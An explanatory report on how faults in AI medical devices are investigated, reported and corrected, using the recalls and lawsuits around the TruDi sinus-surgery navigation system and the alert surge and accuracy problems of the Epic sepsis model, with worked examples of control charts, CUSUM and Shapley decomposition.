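Medical device companies were handling complaints, corrections and recalls under device law long before the AI Act. The Act adds only infringements of fundamental rights to the incidents they must report. Device law requires the manufacturer, which the AI Act calls the provider, to have an internal procedure for removing the causes of failures and to notify regulators and hospitals when a failure could hurt someone. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker added AI in 2021, has been recalled at least five times. Two patients who had strokes blame the AI. The companies involved deny it, and there is not enough public evidence to determine who is right.

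### When a complaint becomes a CAPA

The internal procedure is CAPA (corrective and preventive action). It usually follows ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, which covers corrective action in clause 8.5.2 and preventive action in clause 8.5.3. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the standard part of its rules on 2 February 2026, but the steps hardly changed because the older US rule already required CAPA.

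The provider of the X-ray tool would follow clause 8.5.2 like this:

| Step | What the provider would record |
|---|---|
| Review the failure, including complaints | The hospital's report of the collapsed lung, and any similar reports from elsewhere |
| Determine the cause | The test on 400 stored scans, which pointed to the new scanner software and the raised threshold |
| Decide whether the failure needs action to stop it recurring | Yes, because other hospitals will install the same scanner software |
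| Plan, document and carry out the action | Block untested scanner software, retrain the model, lower the threshold |
| Verify that the action does not harm safety, performance or legal compliance | Tests for false alarms, and for new misses on fixed scanners |
| Review whether the action worked | The miss rate on portable scans after the release |

Clause 8.5.3 has almost the same steps for failures that have not happened yet, and starts from what could go wrong.

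Most complaints never become a CAPA. The standard requires the provider to assess each one and either investigate it or write down why not. Often a correction is enough, such as replacing one faulty probe. Corrective action is for causes that would produce the failure again, and the standard requires only that it be proportionate to the effects of the failure. The standard doesn't say how many complaints should trigger a CAPA, so providers set their own rules. They typically open one at once for anything that could cause serious harm, and after a set number of repeats for lesser faults. A board of quality, engineering, regulatory and clinical staff usually decides whether to open one.

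Everyone on that board works for the company that will pay for the repair, and the regulator may not see the board's reasoning until the next inspection. Hospitals have no vote, but they can make a complaint harder to dismiss by recording it well. The Norwegian Directorate of Health advises hospitals to adapt their reporting systems to capture technical as well as clinical AI incidents. It also lists corrections a hospital can make, including requesting an update from the supplier, phasing the system out and buying another.

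### Reports to regulators and notices to hospitals

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a serious incident more broadly than the AI Act does. It includes a malfunction that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health, so the provider of the X-ray tool would have to report the unread collapsed lung even though the patient recovered. American rules also cover a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

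| Event | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm, or a malfunction that could cause it | Report within 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat | Report within 30 days; 5 working days if it requires urgent action to prevent substantial harm |
| A significant rise in less serious incidents | Trend report | No separate report |
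| A correction or removal to reduce a risk to health | Report before acting, unless the matter is urgent; notify users | Report within 10 working days of starting |

Article 88 of the EU regulation requires the trend report when non-serious incidents or expected side effects become significantly more frequent or severe, and the change could alter the balance of the device's benefits and risks. The provider must state in advance, in its monitoring plan, how often it expects such incidents, over what period it will count them and which statistical method it will use. Trend reporting suits AI well because a model can get slightly worse for thousands of patients without producing one dramatic case. But the provider chooses the method, and a lenient one would delay the report.

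In the EU, a field safety corrective action is a measure that reduces the risk of a serious incident from devices already on the market. The provider explains it to users in a field safety notice, which must describe the fault and its risks without playing them down and tell users what to do. In the United States, the same measure is usually a recall, even if it is a software update. The FDA recommends that companies send it the draft letter and recall strategy before they start the recall, and not wait until they have all the information.

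The FDA puts a recall in Class I if the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II is for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. Class III is for products that are unlikely to cause harm.

A Class II recall of TruDi in September 2023 shows what a hospital receives. TruDi displays the tip of the surgeon's instrument on a scan of the patient's head. With one version of its software and two models of curette, a scraping instrument, the tip on the screen was not where the real tip was. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), this could prolong surgery, cause a leak of the fluid around the brain, impair vision or damage the base of the skull. The notice from Acclarent, the company that sold the system, told hospitals to:

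- stop using the curettes with the system until they had installed software version 2.3.2
- keep the curettes rather than return them
- return a form by email
- pass the notice to the staff concerned, and to any other hospital that had received the products
- post a copy where people would see it

This containment is precise, since surgeons could keep using the system with their other instruments. But the FDA's account of the notice doesn't give the size of the error or include a request to review past operations. It also doesn't mention AI. It lists the cause as "Software Design Change", which could mean a change to any part of the program.

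### TruDi before and after AI

TruDi locates the instrument magnetically. A pad emits a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the system calculates the tip's position from that current. A tracker on the patient's forehead corrects for head movement. The FDA's clearance file for version 3, available from Innolitics, specifies an accuracy of 2 millimetres.

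TruDi's AI uses machine learning to identify structures on the patient's scan and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced these features in 2021, about three years after TruDi went on sale.

In those three years the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. They describe at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved the system showing surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull.

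Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough had strokes after operations in June 2022 and May 2023 that allegedly injured a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. Both are suing in Texas. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi misled the surgeon. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent added AI partly as a marketing tool and accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps the supporting documents from the public. The same surgeon performed both operations, and Acclarent was paying him as a consultant.

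Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. In its view, the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

The courts have not yet settled the question. In June 2024 an appeals court sided with Acclarent in a procedural dispute and told the trial court to vacate an order granting a request by Ralph (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, opinion by Walker, 2024). In February 2026 a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgery, apparently Fernihough's, to resolve between themselves a dispute about disclosing evidence (Law360, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns*, 2026).

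### Why the number of reports cannot settle the cause

Reports rose from 8 in about three years to at least 100 in about four, a roughly ninefold increase in the annual number. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports without knowing the number of operations. If surgeons performed 12.5 times as many TruDi operations in the second period as in the first, the rate did not change. Growth on that scale is possible for a product that was new to the market in 2018, and neither the companies nor the FDA appears to have published figures that would show whether it happened.

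The share of reports that describe an injury also changed little, from one in eight before the AI was added to about one in ten afterwards. More operations, more diligent reporting or a higher failure rate could each produce that pattern.

The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that reports alone cannot establish the cause. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also questions whether a reporting system built for devices in general captures problems specific to AI. A surgeon can see that the icon on the screen is in the wrong place but cannot see which part of the software put it there.

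A provider's investigation can reach a very different conclusion from the initial reports. Reuters found at least 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to the way the data were displayed and some to user confusion. But it declined to explain each case fully, so outsiders can't verify its conclusions about the other 15.

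TruDi's recalls offer another explanation for at least some of the reports. In March 2019, more than two years before the AI arrived, Acclarent recalled 14 suction instruments because faulty calibration made the system display their tips wrongly (RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020), which reproduces the FDA's data). It recalled 1,543 more for faulty calibration in November 2021, and RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) lists damage to the carotid artery among the possible results. Integra recalled another 265 for calibration in July 2024 (RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024)). The curette recall came in between. A fifth recall, in October 2025, covered 1,198 adapters that could make the system inaccurate when combined with certain patient trackers (RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025)).

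None of the five records mentions AI or links a recalled product to a particular injury. But the largest recall, of 1,543 hospital instruments, began within weeks of Acclarent's promotion of the new AI features in October 2021. An investigator comparing the periods before and after the AI was introduced would therefore also be measuring any effect of the recall. The recall may itself have prompted reports, since hospitals are more likely to report an error when they have just read a warning about accuracy.

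The lot numbers in the 2021 calibration recall appear to start with the year and month of manufacture. If so, the oldest recalled instruments date from March 2019, the month of the first calibration recall, and the newest from July 2021. Whatever Acclarent changed after the first recall did not prevent miscalibration in later lots, and the company took more than two years to act on them. The records do not explain the miscalibration, so the two recalls could involve separate faults with the same symptom. Even so, a CAPA effectiveness check that tested the calibration of new lots would probably have found the problem sooner.

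### What evidence would

A magnetic tracker, not the AI, calculates where the tip is, so the AI could have contributed to an injury in two main ways, each requiring a different test. It could have drawn an artery or a safe path in the wrong place on the scan, or the software release that introduced it could have disrupted the tracking code, much as a later design change affected the curettes.

Tracking is the easier of the two to check. For the version 3 clearance, the applicant compared TruDi's positions with those from a highly accurate robot and recorded a typical error of 0.55 millimetres. Integra could repeat that test on the last software version without the AI and the first version with it. It would need to test every type of instrument, because the 2023 fault affected only two models of curette. If the two versions gave the same positions, the release could not have caused a general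 tracking error.

To test how accurately the AI drew the anatomy, investigators would need the scans and software versions from the operations that went wrong. The version 3 clearance doesn't help much because it was based on bench tests without clinical data, and its published summary gives no separate figure for how accurately the software identifies structures.

Suppose investigators obtained the scans from the ten injuries and from 200 uneventful TruDi operations. Surgeons who did not know which scans came from injuries would mark the carotid artery on each one, and the investigators would compare their marks with the AI's. If the AI had misplaced the artery by more than 2 millimetres in 5 of the 10 injury cases (50%) but only 10 of the 200 others (5%), chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference. This design, called a case-control study, does not require the total number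 of operations, which nobody has published. The investigators would still have to establish from screen recordings or logs that the surgeon was using the AI's display at the time, and check whether the operations differed in other ways, such as the surgeon, the instruments or the patient's anatomy.

Much of this evidence, if it still exists, belongs to private companies. Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, is listed as the applicant in the version 3 file, and Acclarent is listed as the manufacturer in the FDA's 2023 recall record. Acclarent has since changed owners. Different companies, each with a lawsuit to consider, may therefore hold the old software versions, complaint files and design records.

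Surgeons still rely on advice that predates TruDi's AI. In 2017 the FDA warned about accuracy errors in surgical navigation systems in general. It told surgeons to check the display repeatedly against a recognisable point of the patient's anatomy and not to rely on a system that stays inaccurate after troubleshooting (American Society of Anesthesiologists, 2017). The advice is sound, but the National Patient Safety Foundation ranks double checks among the weaker actions.

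### How often companies recall AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI-enabled devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls between them. Companies attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delay or loss of function, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical hazards. More than half of the recalls (108) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

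Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues put this at about double the rate for all devices cleared the same way, and Reuters repeated the comparison as a "recall rate". But the 43.4% is a share of recalls, and only 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year.

An AI device can be recalled for a fault outside its AI. A miscalibrated probe and a model that misreads scans would both count as measurement errors. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, though such updates probably fix many AI faults.

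The study's most important finding is that devices without any reported clinical validation (tests on data from patients) had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

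In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later studied largely the same products and found a weaker link between recalls and the lack of a clinical study. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, a difference Lee and colleagues did not adjust for. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for it and other factors, the estimated risk of a recall within a year for a typical device with hardware was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

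Missing validation may still matter, since tests on patients can reveal faults that bench tests cannot. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and part of the original association probably arises because hardware gives a company more things to recall.

Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's incident reports and the field safety notices of 18 European countries for problems that preceded recalls. Problems with how people used the device were the most common (12 of the 43 recalled devices), followed by software problems (11). Investigators therefore have reason to examine how staff use a device before blaming the model. Ren and colleagues also found that field safety notices were associated with recalls, but this is less informative because a notice announces a corrective action, and a recall is often that same action.

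### Updates that the regulator approves in advance

A provider that knows the cause of a fault may still have to wait for permission to release the repair. Since late 2022, American law has allowed a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The plan describes the changes the provider intends to make, their likely benefits and risks, and how it will test them, including what results count as a pass. The provider then needs no new application to release an update that follows the plan.

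The plan for the X-ray tool might allow retraining on images from new scanner software if the new model misses no more than 3 in 100 urgent scans in a test of 400 and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If investigation, retraining and testing took ten weeks, the provider could release the repair in the tenth week. TruDi version 3, which had no such plan, went through a fast-track review in 28 days, according to *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)* (2023). A review of that length would extend the ten weeks to fourteen, and an ordinary review, for which the FDA's target is 90 days, would extend them to about 23.

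A plan saves time only after the cause has been found, and it covers only changes that somebody foresaw. The provider of the X-ray tool could have foreseen new scanner software, but if a company discovers an unexpected cause, the repair will probably fall outside its plan. A plan also does not excuse the provider from reporting a correction or notifying hospitals.

Some repairs need no application. FDA clearance letters refer companies to guidance on software changes. Under that guidance, a change that only restores a device to its cleared specification generally needs documentation but not a new review. If the FDA had cleared the X-ray tool with January's threshold, the provider could put that threshold back. The EU's AI Act has a rule similar to the American plan. When a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not require another assessment.

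### CAPA records when no component is broken

The FDA's entry for the curette recall, "Software Design Change", is accurate but too general to show whether the AI was involved. Kayla Britt of Britt Biocomputing argues that quality records need better categories for AI. In Med Device Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Classify* (2026), Britt imagines a company that uses a language model to summarise departures from its manufacturing procedures. One summary cites a procedure that the company has replaced. Nothing counts as a broken component under the quality system, so the team writes "hallucination" and starts investigating the model. Days later it finds that the search tool that supplies the model's documents had retrieved the old procedure. Rewriting the model's instructions would have left the old procedure in the index, and the team might have closed the CAPA believing it had fixed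 the fault.

Britt would add two fields to every record:

| Field | Options |
|---|---|
| Type of error | Fabrication; misinterpretation; use outside the right context; miscalibrated confidence; exceeding authorised limits; worse performance for a subgroup |
| Where it arose | Training data; document retrieval; the model's operation; interaction with people; coordination of agents; a supplier |

The second field would have been useful for TruDi, though its list would need an entry for conventional code such as the tracking software. The list also fits the X-ray case poorly. Britt places distribution shift under training data, which suggests retraining, but the better repair was to block untested scanner software. The change that made this repair necessary took place in the hospital, which isn't on the list. A form that allows only one origin would also encourage investigators to look for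 a single root cause, a practice Peerally and colleagues criticise. Letting investigators enter several origins would solve most of these problems.

A sequel, Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* (2026), deals with errors that have no specific origin. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so some errors are built into how it works, and no repair at a single point will remove them. Britt calls these errors intrinsic variation, meaning what remains after investigators have excluded every defect they can locate. To recognise it, a provider must measure before launch how often each type of error occurs with each kind of input. Without that baseline, the provider cannot tell whether five errors in a month are normal.

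The distinction can keep a team from looking for a defect that doesn't exist. It could also give a provider an easy way to close a difficult case, because an inadequate search can also fail to locate a cause. A provider that records an error as intrinsic should therefore have to show which defects it tested for, and still decide whether the normal error rate is acceptable. Britt argues from constructed examples, without data on whether the extra fields lead to better repairs. But adding two fields takes little work, and over time they would let a provider count how many of its failures came from the model and how many from everything around it.

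## The Epic sepsis alert: finding the cause of a trend

TruDi's investigators could not establish whether failures were becoming more common, because they had too few reports and no count of operations. A hospital alert that goes off hundreds of times a day leaves a much better record. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Epic Systems, the model's provider, makes medical-records software that serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The sepsis model, released in 2018, uses those records to give every hospital patient a new score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. A score that reaches the hospital's chosen threshold sets off an alert.

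### The alerts of April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital had set its alert threshold at 6. When COVID-19 arrived, its nurses reported that sepsis alerts had risen to a level that felt untenable, as Piatek recounts in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital's existing committee for overseeing clinical AI, led by the physician and researcher Karandeep Singh, switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The committee didn't need Epic's permission, and no law required it to act, though the EU's AI Act will require deployers to suspend a system in some such cases.

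*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh co-signed, calls the alerts spurious. It says the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so a fever that would have suggested a bacterial infection in 2019 might now mean COVID-19.

Singh and others then checked whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. They counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, with a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*).

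| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

One week after the first case, the number of alerts had fallen slightly, but the share of patients with an alert had risen. A hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would have missed this first sign of trouble, because the number of patients had fallen.

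Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, so their study does not show that the alerts were false. They point out that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and should have set off more alerts. The nurses' complaint was valid even if every alert was correct, because they were still interrupted 43% more often.

### When a rise becomes a trigger

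Michigan relied on its nurses to notice the rise. A control chart would have given it a trigger that did not depend on anyone complaining. The hospital plots the share of patients with an alert each day and draws a limit three standard deviations above the usual share. With a usual share of 9% and 400 patients, the standard deviation is

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 400) ≈ 0.0143

and the upper limit is

0.09 + (3 × 0.0143) ≈ 0.133, or 13.3%

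On a normal day about 36 patients have an alert, and it takes 54 to cross the limit. Chance alone would produce that many about once in 500 days.

The limit has to change with the number of patients. If that number falls to 270, the same proportional drop as at the 24 hospitals, chance variation grows and the limit rises to 14.2%. A hospital that followed the average in the table would have reached 15% two weeks after its first COVID-19 case, so its chart would probably have signalled about a week before the point at which Michigan switched the alerts off.

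The formula assumes that patients set off alerts independently and that conditions are similar from day to day. Alert rates in real hospitals vary more than this, because influenza is more common in winter and a patient who stays for a week can be counted in seven daily figures. A hospital should therefore check the calculated limit against its own past rates before relying on it.

Control charts are slow to detect small changes. If the rate rose from 9% to 10.5% and stayed there, a daily reading would cross 13.3% only about once a month. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart does better by adding up small deviations. Each day the hospital takes yesterday's total, adds today's rate and subtracts an allowance, usually the midpoint between the normal rate and the rate it wants to detect. Here that is 9.75%. If the total falls below zero, it restarts at zero:

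new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's rate − 9.75)

Daily rates of 10.5%, 9.0% and 11.5% would give totals of 0.75, 0 and 1.75. At the normal rate the total keeps returning to zero, but if the rate rises to 10.5%, the total climbs by an average of 0.75 points a day. A hospital that investigates when the total passes 7 will detect this change in about ten days and have a false alarm roughly once every two years. Lowering the limit to 4 would shorten the delay to about six days but produce a false alarm about every three months. If a false alarm takes an analyst one morning to investigate, most hospitals should accept the lower limit.

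Either chart would have caught the jump to 21% on the first day. CUSUM is more useful for slow changes, such as those in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a study of sepsis prediction in intensive care. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, 11 of them with sepsis, a model trained on data from 2008–2010 would miss one more sepsis case and wrongly flag seven more of the other 89 patients than it would have at its 2008–2010 error rates.

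The frequency of checks matters as much as the limit. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example in which staff review a model's accuracy every quarter and revalidate the model if accuracy falls below a set level or the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10%. These triggers are clear, but the rise in 2020 took three weeks, so a quarterly review could have missed it while it was happening.

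### Dividing the rise among its causes

A chart shows only that the rate has changed. Suppose that respiratory patients make up 10% of a hospital's admissions and 30% of them set off an alert, compared with 7% of other patients. The overall alert rate is

(0.1 × 30) + (0.9 × 7) = 9.3%

A pandemic then raises the share of respiratory patients to 40%. If each group sets off alerts as often as before, the overall rate becomes

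(0.4 × 30) + (0.6 × 7) = 16.2%

The changed mix of patients has raised the alert rate by 6.9 points, although the model scores each kind of patient as it used to. If the hospital measures an alert rate of 21%, the other 4.8 points must come from changes within the patient groups. It might find that 42% of respiratory patients now set off an alert, while other patients remain at 7%. The respiratory patients may be sicker than last year's, doctors may be ordering more tests, or a software update may have altered how the records store a measurement. The investigators have to check each possibility separately.

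The division also depends on the order of the calculation. If the analyst first raises the respiratory rate to 42% while those patients are still 10% of admissions, the overall rate goes up by only 1.2 points, which leaves 10.5 for the change in mix. Neither order is more correct than the other. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, takes the average over all the orders:

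- mix of patients: (6.9 + 10.5) / 2 = 8.7 points
- change within groups: (4.8 + 1.2) / 2 = 3.0 points

The result also depends on how the hospital groups patients. If it separated COVID-19 patients from other respiratory patients, part of the change within groups might turn out to be a change in the mix of patients.

Cancelled operations can explain less than half of the rise in alerts to 21% of patients. This is a rough limit, because the published totals for the 24 hospitals do not divide patients into groups. The hospitals had 3,525 fewer patients three weeks after the first case than three weeks before it. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come to only 14.4% of the patients who remained. The rest of the rise came from about 410 additional alerts a day, among new patients, patients who had become sicker, or patients whom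 the model now scored differently.

These are all forms of distribution shift in the model's inputs. The letter's claim about fever concerns another form, in which the same inputs indicate a different chance of sepsis than before. An alert rate cannot reveal that form, because it depends only on the inputs and the model. If half of all fevers had a new cause but patients' records looked the same, the model would produce as many alerts as before, and more of them would be wrong. The rise from 9% to 21% is therefore evidence that the inputs changed. Checking whether fever had also become a poorer sign of sepsis would require data on patients' outcomes.

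Finlayson and colleagues group the sources of shift into technology, population and setting, and behaviour. Their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives examples of each. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care deteriorated suddenly when the data-management software changed, because the new software recorded identical measurements differently. Engineers restored the model's performance by modifying the data input, a much smaller repair than retraining. A model for rheumatoid arthritis had an accuracy score of 0.91 at a university hospital but 0.74 at a public one. When Medicare, the American public insurer, introduced new payment codes, recorded diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, which suggests that hospitals' coding had changed more than their patients had.

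*"Why did the Model Fail?"* (Haoran Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley values to divide a change in a model's accuracy among such causes. The analyst starts with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. For a sepsis model, the graph might separate three mechanisms: how common each illness is, what vital signs each illness produces, and how often a patient with a given illness and vital signs develops sepsis. For each of the eight combinations of these mechanisms, the method estimates how accurate the model would be if only those mechanisms had changed, by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. It then averages each mechanism's effect over the six orders in which the three could change.

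The answer depends on the graph being correct, and the graph must include every common cause of the variables. The old data must also contain every kind of case found in the new data. This second condition failed in April 2020, because the 2019 data included no patients with COVID-19 and so could not be reweighted to match the new cases.

*A Hierarchical Decomposition for Explaining ML Performance Discrepancies* (Jean Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need a complete causal graph. It first splits a change in performance into the part due to a shift in patients' characteristics and the part due to a shift in how outcomes depend on those characteristics. It then divides each part among individual variables and calculates margins of error. An analyst could use it to find, for example, that most of a loss in performance came from a change in how one laboratory test relates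 to outcomes. But both methods require the outcomes of patients treated after the change, which a hospital may not have.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The model scores a patient within minutes, but the hospital learns much later whether the patient had sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers use, a case requires signs of a suspected infection, such as orders for a culture and antibiotics, together with failing organs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers four health systems, where the typical patient with sepsis stayed in hospital for 6 to 11 days and the typical patient without it for a day or less. If a hospital confirms diagnoses at discharge and checks last week's admissions too early, it will have results mainly for patients without sepsis, and its alerts will look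 less accurate than they are.

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* suggests testing a model on each new case as its outcome becomes available. This detects a change as early as the outcomes allow, but some outcomes never become available because a successful alert can prevent the sepsis it predicted.

Suppose that 100 patients set off an alert and that 40 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 15 of the 40 cases. The hospital's records then show 25 cases among the 100 alerts, so the alerts appear to be right 25% of the time instead of 40%. The more cases doctors prevent, the less accurate the alerts appear. A hospital could mistake this for a decline in the model and switch off an alert that was saving lives.

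Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how to correct the figure by adding back the cases that the alerts prevented:

25/100 + 15/100 = 40%

The 15 is the hard number to find, because nobody can observe a case that did not happen. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how many more patients received treatment after the model's introduction and how much that treatment reduces the risk. In their simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. But the estimate assumes that the hospital has recorded everything that affects both treatment and outcome, which no test can confirm. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it needs further work before a hospital could use it on a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

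The simplest alternative is to withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients and compare their scores with their outcomes. This is accurate but may put them at risk. Hospitals can also monitor death rates, but these may not improve even if the model is accurate, for instance because doctors ignore it. CUSUM methods designed for this problem do not fully solve it either. One that looks for changes in calibration becomes less effective as clinicians' trust in the model grows, according to Ansari and colleagues.

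### A fault older than the pandemic

The most important evidence about the Epic model came from patients Michigan treated before COVID-19. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model produced alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. (The 18% is higher than the usual 9% because it covers whole stays rather than single days.) Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis.

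The study also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis receives a higher score than one who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Michigan's researchers found 0.63.

A control chart could not have revealed this, because its baseline would have come from 2019, when the model was already performing poorly, and every reading near 9% would have looked normal. Investigators who settled on COVID-19 as the cause would have restored the alerts after the first wave and ended their inquiry. Although Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee had decommissioned the model, Michigan returned to it at some point. Wong and colleagues report that all four health systems in their 2026 study, including Michigan, ran alerts from the original version until they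 installed its successor, which Michigan did in November 2024.

Singh traced the gap between the two AUC figures to how Epic defined sepsis when it developed the model. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also treated the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, as the start of sepsis. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

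Researchers at Michigan later measured the effect of that timing in 77,000 adult patients. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A high score often reflected a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis, so the alert gave the doctor little new information.

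The fault also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses. As in the X-ray case, an average across all customers would have hidden these differences.

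### Four possible remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Who could apply it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The score that sets off an alert | The hospital | Fewer false alerts usually mean more missed cases |
| Recalibration | The probability that each score represents | Epic, or a hospital with analysts and recent outcomes | Usually leaves patients in the same order of risk |
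| Retraining | How the model combines its inputs | Epic; with the newer version, also the hospital | Needs a large number of recent outcomes |
| Suspension | Whether staff receive alerts | The hospital | Removes the correct alerts as well |

The right choice depends on the cause. If only the mix of patients has changed, the score may be as reliable as before for each patient, and the hospital mainly needs enough staff to respond. Raising the threshold would reduce alerts, but at Michigan a threshold of 6 already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

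Recalibration is appropriate when a score no longer corresponds to the same risk. If 6% of patients with a score of 6 once developed sepsis and only 3% do now, recalibration changes the 6 to a 3. The patients stay in the same order, so this affects alerts in the same way as raising the threshold. The hospital can achieve more by recalibrating groups separately, for example by lowering only the scores of respiratory patients, because this can change the order.

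Neither measure could fix a model trained on the wrong definition of sepsis. The model had to be retrained with a better definition, and only Epic could do that for the original version. Retraining would also have been impossible in April 2020, because it requires many cases with known outcomes and the pandemic was a few weeks old.

The remaining option was to suspend the alerts. In 2019, they had gone off in about 150 hospital stays a week, but only about four of those were for patients who had sepsis and did not receive antibiotics in time. If the model was still performing as it had in 2019, suspending the alerts would have deprived staff of roughly four useful warnings a week. Nobody knows how many of those warnings would have led to faster treatment. With nurses already overwhelmed, the committee's decision seems right, even if its explanation for the extra alerts was incomplete.

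### What Epic changed

Epic started work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan validation appeared, and released it to customers in 2022, according to Becker's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version used Sepsis-3 instead of Epic's old definition of sepsis. It also used a large set of decision trees instead of a formula with fixed weights, and hospitals could train it on their own patients.

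*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospitals of Mass General Brigham did this. Epic supplied the design and the list of inputs. The hospitals matched the inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters from 2023. In 2024 they ran it silently for almost six months, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians, so that treatment prompted by its alerts could not hide the outcome. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis.

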